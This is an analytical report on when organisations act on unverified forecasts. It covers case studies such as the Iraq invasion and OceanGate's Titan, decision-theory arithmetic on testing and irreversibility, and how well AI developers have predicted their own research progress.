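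United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 to check independently for banned weapons. They visited sites that included some suggested by Western intelligence, and found no stockpiles. In early March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said he needed months, not years, to finish the work. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

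The inspectors could not prove that Iraq had no weapons, because Iraq might have hidden them well. But their failure to find any should have reduced leaders' confidence. Suppose a leader was 90% sure that stockpiles existed, and thought each tip from an intelligence agency had a one-in-five chance of leading to them if they did. After ten independent tips led to nothing, he should have been only about 50% sure.

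Leaders had even clearer warnings about the occupation. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which brings together the views of American intelligence agencies, warned that Iraq's rival groups might fight one another unless an occupying force prevented it. In February General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told senators that the occupation could require several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, dismissed this, saying it was hard to imagine needing more troops to stabilise Iraq than to conquer it. Leaders acted on the agencies' mistaken judgment about weapons but gave little weight to their largely accurate warning about the aftermath.

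Blair told the British inquiry led by Sir John Chilcot that nobody could have foreseen the difficulties that followed the invasion of Iraq. *The Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) rejected this defence because officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal conflict, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion. These warnings are stronger evidence of a bad decision than the outcome alone. Chilcot reported that at least 150,000 Iraqis had died by July 2009, most of them civilians.

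### How the cases compare

| Case | Forecast | Available check | Commitment | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Sensors would warn of hull failure in time to surface | Testing a model of the final design until it broke; outside certification | Taking passengers to the Titanic | Director of marine operations, director of engineering, industry experts | Five deaths |
| Internet traffic | Traffic would keep doubling every 100 days | Carriers' own traffic data; simple arithmetic | Borrowing to lay fibre-optic cable | Odlyzko and Coffman | A glut of fibre and many bankruptcies, with other causes besides the forecast |
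| Zillow Offers | Zillow could predict prices three to six months ahead | Resale prices, before buying more homes | Buying thousands of homes | Nobody identified in its filings | About $880 million lost in 2021; business closed |
| Iraq | Troops would find banned weapons, and the occupation would be manageable | More time for UN inspectors; existing warnings about the aftermath | Invasion and occupation | Some intelligence analysts, General Shinseki | No stockpiles; at least 150,000 Iraqi deaths by 2009 |

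The cases differ most in how easily leaders could have changed course. A country can't undo an invasion, and a telecoms company can't recover the cost of digging a trench, but OceanGate could have stopped before any dive and Zillow before any purchase. Zillow stopped once its losses became obvious. OceanGate carried on after the bang in 2022, partly because it had misread the data that could have revealed the damage.

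The checks would also have cost very different amounts. Another scale model would have cost OceanGate far less than the full-size hull. Waiting for the inspectors in Iraq would have meant keeping a large army in the Gulf for months, at great expense and with no guarantee of a clear answer. The forecasts about Iraq's weapons were therefore harder to verify than OceanGate's forecast about its sensors, although the consequences of being wrong were far worse.

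### The problem of studying only failures

These four cases can show how an organisation came to rely on a bad forecast and whether it could have found the error in time. They were selected because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often organisations that act on unverified forecasts fail. Governments hold inquiries into disasters and companies explain write-downs to their shareholders, but when an untested forecast turns out well, usually nobody investigates how well founded it was.

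Studying only disasters can make risky strategies look worse than they are. Business writers often make the opposite mistake and study only surviving companies. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argued that this may lead people to overrate risky strategies, because they don't see the companies that tried them and disappeared.

Whether a case counts as a failure may also depend on when it is judged. Opendoor, a competitor that bought more homes than Zillow in the third quarter of 2021, stayed in business when Zillow Offers closed. Anyone comparing the two that winter might have concluded that Opendoor was better at forecasting prices. A year later, after interest rates had risen sharply, Opendoor reported a quarterly loss of $928 million.

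Ignored warnings are especially hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 organisations each make a large bet on an untested forecast, and 100 of the bets fail. Leaders had ignored an expert's objection in 80 of the failures. If they had also ignored one in 720 of the 900 successes, the failure rate would be 10% whether or not they had ignored an objection. If they had ignored one in only 90 of the successes, 47% of the bets made over an objection would have failed, compared with about 2% of the others. Inquiries into the failures alone couldn't distinguish these two cases, because they would find 80 ignored objections in both. Researchers would have to list the bets when leaders made them, and then follow the successes as closely as the failures.

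## When is it reasonable to act before a forecast has been verified?

Every organisation that tries something new has to act before it can be sure of the result. Some forecasts can only be tested by acting on them, so a company that waited for proof of every one would never launch a product. Whether an organisation should act on an unverified forecast depends mainly on how much it would lose if the forecast were wrong and how much it would cost to test the forecast first.

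### Overconfidence and innovation

Overconfident leaders may be better at innovation. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low, 2012) studied companies between 1993 and 2003. It judged chief executives' confidence from share options and press coverage, as Malmendier and Tate had done. Companies with overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and invested more in innovation. They also obtained more patents and patent citations than other companies that spent the same on research and development.

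The advantage appeared only in innovative industries. Hirshleifer and colleagues also found no link between overconfidence and lower sales, lower profits relative to assets or a lower stock-market valuation, so the extra risk did not obviously hurt shareholders. As with the finance chiefs' investments, however, the findings don't show that confidence caused the advantage.

Research is a good place to be overconfident because a failed project usually costs little compared with what a successful one earns. Suppose a drug company can try a new compound that will make a profit of £20 million if it works and lose £1 million if it doesn't. The attempt is worthwhile on average if the chance of success is better than about 5%. A chief executive who puts the chance at 50% when it is really 10% is badly wrong, but is still right to try the compound. A colleague who puts it at 3% would wrongly reject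 the compound, even though that estimate is closer to the truth.

According to *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, confidence is useful when a company has valuable but risky technologies to develop, but it can also lead managers to misjudge an investment's value and risk.

### Does ignorance help good projects start?

In *The principle of the hiding hand*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1967) went further and claimed that planners do better if they don't know what lies ahead. His example was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. Its planners expected to make pulp from the nearby bamboo forests, but soon after the mill opened, 85% of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from other parts of the country and looked for faster-growing species, and the mill survived. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built it if they had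 foreseen the trouble.

Hirschman argued that people underestimate both the difficulty of a project and their own ability to solve problems. The two errors roughly cancel, so people start good projects that they would otherwise have been too timid to attempt. He called this the Hiding Hand and thought it was typical of projects.

In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg objected that Hirschman had studied only 11 projects and had admitted in private that he wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's principle on 2,062 projects in 104 countries. He reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. On average, this was not true of any of the eight project types. Railways cost 40% more than forecast and carried 34% fewer passengers. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this pattern the Malevolent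 Hiding Hand, because planners underestimate the difficulties and overestimate their ability to cope.

Several scholars replied that the test was unfair. Lepenies (2018) thought Flyvbjerg's method unsuited to judging qualitative work like Hirschman's. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that Flyvbjerg had ignored what projects deliver over their whole lives. Flyvbjerg had measured benefits by use in the first year, but a railway that is half empty when it opens may fill up as towns grow around its stations. In a sample of 161 World Bank projects, Ika found that Hirschman's pattern was the more common of the two.

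In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg accepted that about one project in five fits Hirschman's description, but pointed out that Hirschman had called the pattern typical.

The best evidence for Hirschman comes from dams, because researchers have estimated their benefits over 40 years. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins examined 43 dams in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (2023). Fourteen went well over budget but still produced benefits worth more than they cost, gaining about $11.3 billion in total. Nine others went over budget and lost a total of about $2.3 billion. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins conclude that there is a case for going ahead with promising dams before anyone has quantified every risk.

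However, a dam that overran its budget and still paid for itself supports Hirschman's argument only if planners would have rejected it had they known its true cost. The study's figures suggest that this was true of only four of the 14 such dams. One was Yantan in China, which was forecast to produce $561 million in benefits but cost $858 million and produced $2.1 billion. At the other ten, the forecast benefits were larger than the eventual cost, so planners who knew the cost could have approved the dam anyway. The four dams that fit Hirschman's argument gained about $1.8 billion in total, which is less than the nine failures lost. Planners might have approved some of those nine even with accurate costs, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable, but they offer little support for relying on ignorance of the true cost.

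Promoters can also use Hirschman's argument to justify estimates they know are too low. In 2013 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, defended a transport terminal that was about $300 million over budget. He wrote that "if people knew the real cost from the start, nothing would ever be approved". But he also wrote that the people behind such projects had always known the first estimate was too low. Only the public was unaware, which makes this strategic misrepresentation.

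Even where Hirschman was right, his principle can't help a leader decide, because nobody can choose to be unaware of a difficulty they know about. A leader who thinks her staff underrate their own ingenuity can say so and raise the forecast openly, so that others can examine her reasons.

### How likely does success have to be?

Suppose an action gains *G* if a forecast is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, and the forecast has a probability *p* of being right. On average, acting brings in

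*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is more than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

For example, a manufacturer might consider demolishing its factory and building one that uses a new process. If the process works, the company gains £10 million. If it fails, the company loses £90 million. The break-even probability is 90 / (10 + 90), or 90%. The engineers are 95% sure that the process will work, so the company expects to gain £5 million (0.95 × £10 million − 0.05 × £90 million). If the true chance is only 70%, the expected result is a loss of £20 million.

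The risk of overconfidence matters even if the chief executive thinks her engineers are probably right. Suppose she thinks there is a four-in-five chance that their 95% is right and a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 70%. Her overall probability is then 90%, which leaves no expected profit. Given how overconfident finance chiefs and security officials were when researchers checked, one in five is generous to the engineers.

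*L* has to include losses to outsiders and, if losing £90 million would bankrupt the company, the further cost of bankruptcy. Either addition raises the break-even probability.

### What is a test worth?

The manufacturer could build a small pilot plant first. If the pilot showed for certain whether the process works, the company would build the full factory only if the process worked. At a 95% chance of success, it would expect to make £9.5 million before paying for the pilot, compared with £5 million if it built the factory straight away. It should therefore be willing to pay up to £4.5 million for the pilot.

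That £4.5 million is the 5% chance of failure multiplied by the £90 million loss. The possible gain doesn't affect this figure, because if the process works, the company gets the gain with or without a pilot. In a 1983 paper on investment, the economist Ben Bernanke called a similar result the "bad news principle": the reason to wait before an irreversible investment is the chance of learning something bad.

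The more overconfident a leader is, the more she will undervalue the pilot. If the true chance of success is 70%, the pilot prevents a 30% chance of losing £90 million, so it is worth £27 million to a company that would otherwise build. But a chief executive who believes the 95% figure will pay no more than £4.5 million for it, and one who is certain of success will pay nothing.

Real tests make mistakes but can still be useful. Suppose the pilot passes 90% of processes that would work and 20% of those that would fail. If the true chance of success is 70%, a company that builds only after a pass will make about £900,000 on average. That is less than the £7 million it would make with a perfect test, but better than losing £20 million.

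A test may also take too long. If the delay halves the gain to £5 million, a company with a true 95% chance of success expects £4.75 million from waiting, slightly less than it would make by building now, so even a free test would not be worth having. But time pressure doesn't make the process any more likely to work, so a company with a true 70% chance would still lose £20 million on average by building now.

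Waiting is worth most when the company can't undo the action. Suppose the manufacturer could keep its old factory running, try the new one for a month, and abandon it for a loss of only £20 million. The break-even probability would fall to 20 / (10 + 20), or 67%, and building would make sense even if the true probability of success were 70%. The month of operation would test the forecast. If the company had already demolished the old factory, it would learn the same thing in that month but couldn't go back.

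In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that decision-makers should count the loss of flexibility against any irreversible step, even if they are indifferent to risk. That loss matters only if they would have learnt something by waiting. If a company waits a year without building a pilot or gathering data, it has the same forecast and one year less to profit from it. Delay can also do permanent harm, since a treatment that arrives a year late can't help the patients who died in the meantime.

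### What if the argument behind the forecast is wrong?

For some actions, the possible loss is so large that even a tiny chance of it would be too much. Nobody can estimate such a chance by counting past disasters, so experts calculate it from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the experts' argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

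P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*),

where the vertical line means "given".

Suppose a safety study puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the study contains a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then (0.99 × 1 in a million) + (0.01 × 1 in a thousand), or about eleven in a million, which is eleven times the study's figure. About ten of those eleven come from the possibility that the study is flawed.

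Refining the same argument would barely help. If the experts reduced their estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the total risk would fall only from eleven in a million to ten. A second argument that reached the same conclusion by a different route would help much more. If it also had a 1% chance of a flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both arguments were flawed would be 1 in 10,000, and the total risk would fall to about 1.1 in a million. Two teams that rely on the same theory don't provide this protection, because a mistake in the theory would invalidate both their results.

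A 1% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly in rounding or copying.

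Physicists made a more serious mistake when they assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

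The analysis did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars around it. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could make this observation only on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw did no harm, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on.

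Some experts quote probabilities far smaller than any argument could support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. When an estimate is that low, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument behind it is wrong.

One objection to Ord and colleagues' reasoning is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so disaster seems just as likely if the pencil stays on the desk. A more serious difficulty is that people can only guess how likely disaster would be if the safety argument failed. In the example above, changing that guess from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 reduces the total risk from eleven in a million to about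 1.1 in a million. The formula can't settle such a disagreement, but to use it both sides have to state the number they disagree about.

### The atmosphere and the hydrogen bomb

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might become hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it could not, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945.

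Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report for the Los Alamos laboratory dated August 1946, a year after the test. They found that burning air would always radiate energy away faster than the reactions could replace it, even if nitrogen was much more reactive than they expected. But they acknowledged that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and recommended further work.

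Arthur Compton, who had led part of the wartime bomb project, would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, according to the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with him. Bethe insisted in 1976 that the physicists had never worked with such a probability, because they had shown that ignition was impossible. In the formula, that makes the chance of disaster zero if their argument is sound, but still leaves the chance that it isn't. That remaining chance matters because a calculated risk of one in a million would have been within Compton's limit, while the eleven in a million in the earlier example would have exceeded it.

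Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but Los Alamos got a later calculation badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, its scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Ord and colleagues report that the scientists predicted an explosion equivalent to between four and eight million tonnes of TNT, but the actual figure was 15 million. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

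The designers understood the physics they were using and knew that lives depended on the answer, but they left a reaction out of the model. Their mistake is a good reason to doubt that the chance of a flaw in either calculation was as low as one in a million, though it doesn't mean that the atmosphere calculation was likely to be wrong too.

### When any one of several organisations can act

A forecast becomes more dangerous when several organisations could act on it and the consequences would affect everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Each must decide whether publishing the discovery would do more good than harm, and if only one of them thinks it would, that scientist can publish it and expose everyone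 to the consequences.

Suppose five organisations are each considering a project that, unknown to them, would do £10 million of net harm. Each estimates the project's net value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of £10 million, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Each has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, but the chance that at least one does is about 58%. With ten organisations, it is about 82%. As with the optimizer's curse, the largest favourable error tends to determine whether anyone goes ahead.

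The organisations could avoid most of the danger by voting. If the project needed three votes out of five, the chance of approval would fall to about 3%. If they can't consult one another, each could require a larger margin before acting. If all five acted only when their estimates were above about £8 million, the chance that any of them went ahead would fall to about 17%.

Giving every organisation a veto would create the opposite problem. If the project would do £10 million of good and all five had to agree, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would wrongly block it. Bostrom and his co-authors recognise this danger too. Their advice to conform is less useful when the other organisations all rely on the same faulty study, because their agreement is then no more reliable than one organisation's judgement.

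An organisation that is alone in wanting to act should therefore ask why the others have held back. They may have lacked the money. But if they had the same evidence and the means to act, their reluctance is evidence against the forecast. The unilateralist's curse matters much less when each company bears its own losses, as with most research projects. If five drug companies disagree about a compound, the most optimistic one can try it at its own expense, and patients benefit if it was right.

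### Making vaccines before the results

In May 2020, the American government launched Operation Warp Speed to speed up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. Drug companies usually wait for trial results before they start large-scale production, because many vaccines fail. The government paid companies to prepare factories and make doses while the trials were still running, and accepted that it might have to throw the doses away. It also backed several vaccines based on different technologies, so that one scientific setback was unlikely to stop them all.

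The break-even rule shows why this was sensible. Suppose early production of a vaccine costs $2 billion, and a successful vaccine that arrives months sooner is worth $50 billion, or $48 billion after paying for production. The government should go ahead if the vaccine has more than a 4% chance of working, and it can be confident of that without a reliable forecast.

Injecting healthy people with an untested vaccine is a much riskier commitment. Doctors can't take back a dose, and a harmful vaccine could injure many people and put others off vaccines that work. Warp Speed therefore kept the large randomised trials. Moderna, one of the companies it funded, gave about 30,000 volunteers either its vaccine or a placebo. Of the 196 who fell ill with Covid-19 in the main analysis, 185 had received the placebo. Regulators authorised the vaccine in December 2020, when Moderna already had doses ready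 to ship.

Some of Warp Speed's expectations were too optimistic. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate their vaccine because it produced a weak response in older people. The programme also fell far short of its target of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021. These setbacks added expense and delay, but they did not lead anyone to receive a vaccine that had failed its trial.

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial had begun. The developers later reported that the vaccine was about 92% effective, although some outside scientists questioned their data. Even if the figure was right, Russian officials did not have it when they approved the vaccine.

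## How well have AI developers predicted their own progress?

Like the vaccine makers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models have to spend heavily before they know whether the product works. These frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They book computing capacity, or compute, for a new model long before they can use it, and they base that decision partly on forecasts of their own progress.

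Some of these forecasts are much easier to check than others. A developer that predicts the result of a training run learns within months whether it was right, but it needs a careful experiment to find out whether AI has made its staff faster. Public predictions about what AI will do by a certain date should be easy to check, but their wording has often left their meaning open to dispute.

### Predicting a training run

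A language model learns by trying to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute, and a scaling law describes the pattern with a formula such as

*L*(*C*) = *c* + *aC*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. The constant *c* is the level that the loss approaches however much compute the developer adds, while *a* and *b* determine how far and how quickly it falls towards that level.

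Suppose a company trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and measures losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14. The first tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is four-fifths as much. If the company assumes this ratio holds for every further tenfold increase, it can forecast a loss of about 1.76 for a run with a million units, 10,000 times as large as its biggest test. Under the same assumption, the loss would never fall below 1.50, however much compute the company used.

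Small errors have a large effect when the curve is extrapolated this far. If the third loss had been 2.15, the same method would have predicted 1.84 at a million units, so a change of 0.01 in one small run would have moved the forecast by 0.08. Developers therefore fit the curve to more than three runs.

According to the technical report for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, OpenAI very closely predicted the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted fairly well GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems. But OpenAI acknowledged that it could not reliably predict every ability. On one test, which asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

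Forecasts of training loss are closer to being verified than most forecasts in this report, because a developer can compare prediction with result after every run and build up a record. But outsiders can't see that record. OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecast together with the result, and a developer that published only its successes would look well calibrated whatever its full record was.

### Why a good loss forecast may not predict a good model

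Customers pay for a model that can write software or answer legal questions, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee either. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which other researchers had tested models of different sizes. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly enough to extrapolate from the loss. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too erratic to show a usable trend.

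A model's score can jump suddenly even when the model is improving steadily. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right to succeed. If it has a 50% chance of getting each step right, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it will succeed 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. A developer that had tested only the weakest models would have seen almost no progress to extrapolate. Scoring each step separately would reveal the improvement in this example, but Lourie and colleagues note that changing the scoring method doesn't remove every jump.

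A forecast can also depend on which text the developer uses to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models became good at answering questions about a conversation sooner than the C4 models did. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. Details of the test also mattered. On a set of common-sense questions, one research project's models improved smoothly. Another project's models did not, and that project offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

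The 39% figure comes from one project's models and tests, and the models in such studies are far smaller than commercial ones, so it does not estimate how often frontier developers' forecasts succeed. Some tasks may look unpredictable only because small models do little better than guessing. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might solve the problem, and conclude that researchers have to confirm a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it. They also cite a 2025 survey by Margaret Li and colleagues, which found that published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and sensitive to the formula and fitting method.

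Developers now make many of their gains after the first stage of training, by rewarding the model for solving problems. A scaling law fitted to the first stage doesn't cover those gains. Even a correct forecast of a test score may be of little use by the time the model is ready. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that scaling laws have been fairly regular, but that within two years of their release, leading tests often become too easy to distinguish the best models.

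### Does AI make programmers faster?

AI developers increasingly plan on the assumption that AI will speed up their staff and bring the next model sooner. Their staff say that AI does speed them up, but a randomised trial in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them.

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on established open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

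Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that because the tasks differed in difficulty, METR compared the time each one took with a prediction the programmer had made before knowing whether AI would be allowed. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate than the programmers'. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning specialists had predicted 38%.

The trial was small, and the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they may have had less to gain from AI than newcomers would. The tools have also improved since then. In a follow-up with later ones, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

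METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes its explanation that more programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose half of all programmers save 40% of their time and refuse to join, while the other half save 5%. The trial will find a saving of 5%, although the average is 22.5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself.)

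Surveys avoid these problems, but they rely on people's own estimates, which the first trial showed can be wrong. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. The 1.3 estimate is for the period when the programmers in that trial were working more slowly with AI, although the survey respondents were a different group and were estimating value rather than speed.

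The evidence therefore supports a real improvement since early 2025, but not a precise figure for it. The first trial still shows that a company can't find out how much time AI saves by asking the people who use it.

### Predictions with a deadline

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. He didn't say whose code he meant. In October he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed this. He pointed out that the percentage depended on which code Anthropic counted, since programmers use AI to write many short scripts that they run once and throw away.

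Merged code, which a company has accepted into its shared software, is a stricter measure. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of more than 90% from November 2026. By this measure, Anthropic apparently reached 90% between eight and fourteen months after the latest date in Amodei's forecast. If he meant all the code in the world, his forecast was further off, because few companies can have adopted Claude faster than Anthropic did.

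Amodei was much less wrong about the direction than about the date. Concluding in September 2025 that AI would never write most of Anthropic's code would have been a bigger mistake. But the date matters to anyone who acts on the forecast. A company that stopped hiring programmers in March 2025 because of it could have been short of staff for a year or more. Writing 90% of the code is also not the same as doing 90% of the work, since somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

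That same March, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. As of November 2026, the deadline had not passed and the evidence was mixed. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents to produce a machine-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. But they also quote Anthropic as saying that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of AI research that the company had measured. Anthropic didn't name a test or a judge, so people may still disagree after the deadline about whether the forecast came true.

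In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, but said that OpenAI might fail to meet it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

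Help Net Security reported that month that people had stepped in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This doesn't refute the claim, because human interns need help too, but it shows how much depends on the amount of help the definition allows. OpenAI set the goal, decided what would count as meeting it, and measured the result. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

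### Experts who expected too little

Independent experts have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters put it at 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

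The superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI achieved on three other tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, so bad luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for the 2.3% forecast alone. These errors are not independent, because they all followed from underestimating the general pace of progress. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating that pace.

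Experts have also been moving their longer-range forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. The revision doesn't prove that the old date was wrong or the new one right. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge anyone's calibration on such questions.

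Experts can underestimate AI progress on tests and still be right to doubt a developer's timetable, because a model can pass a mathematics exam with a clear marking scheme years before it can run a research programme. Developers see unreleased models that outsiders don't, but they also gain customers and investors when people expect rapid progress. The experts' errors are a good reason for a developer to prepare for faster progress than experts predict, but they don't show that the developer's own forecast is correct, and it could still be too optimistic.

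### When developers measure themselves

Anthropic tracks how much of its research AI does on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a piece of work if it completes most of the task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

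Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. If those models overrate AI's contribution, the measured share of AI-led work will be too high. For example, if Claude led 15% of the work, and the rating model correctly identified all of that but also mislabelled 13% of the rest as led by Claude, Anthropic would measure 26%.

However, if the rating model had always inflated its ratings this much, the February figure would have been much higher. It was below 1%, so the model was wrongly promoting less than 1% of the work at that time, and a constant bias can't explain the rise. The bias could have grown if Anthropic changed the model, or if work became harder to classify as people and AI shared more of it. The trend is therefore more believable than the exact level, but outsiders would need to rate a sample of the same work to be sure of either.

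Counting code can also mislead, because a line written with AI may be less useful than one written without it. Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming a line of code was as useful as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, for instance, the eightfold increase in code represents only a fourfold increase in work done.

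Staff surveys have produced the most dramatic figures. After Anthropic reported that employees using its Mythos model felt about four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company for its own estimate of the true speedup and suggested that an outside group survey the staff. METR (2026) had already objected, in its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, that a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

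By October 2026, Anthropic employees were estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. For example, if half the time needed to improve a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on training runs that AI can't speed up, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

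### An outside look at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview staff from August to October 2026. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

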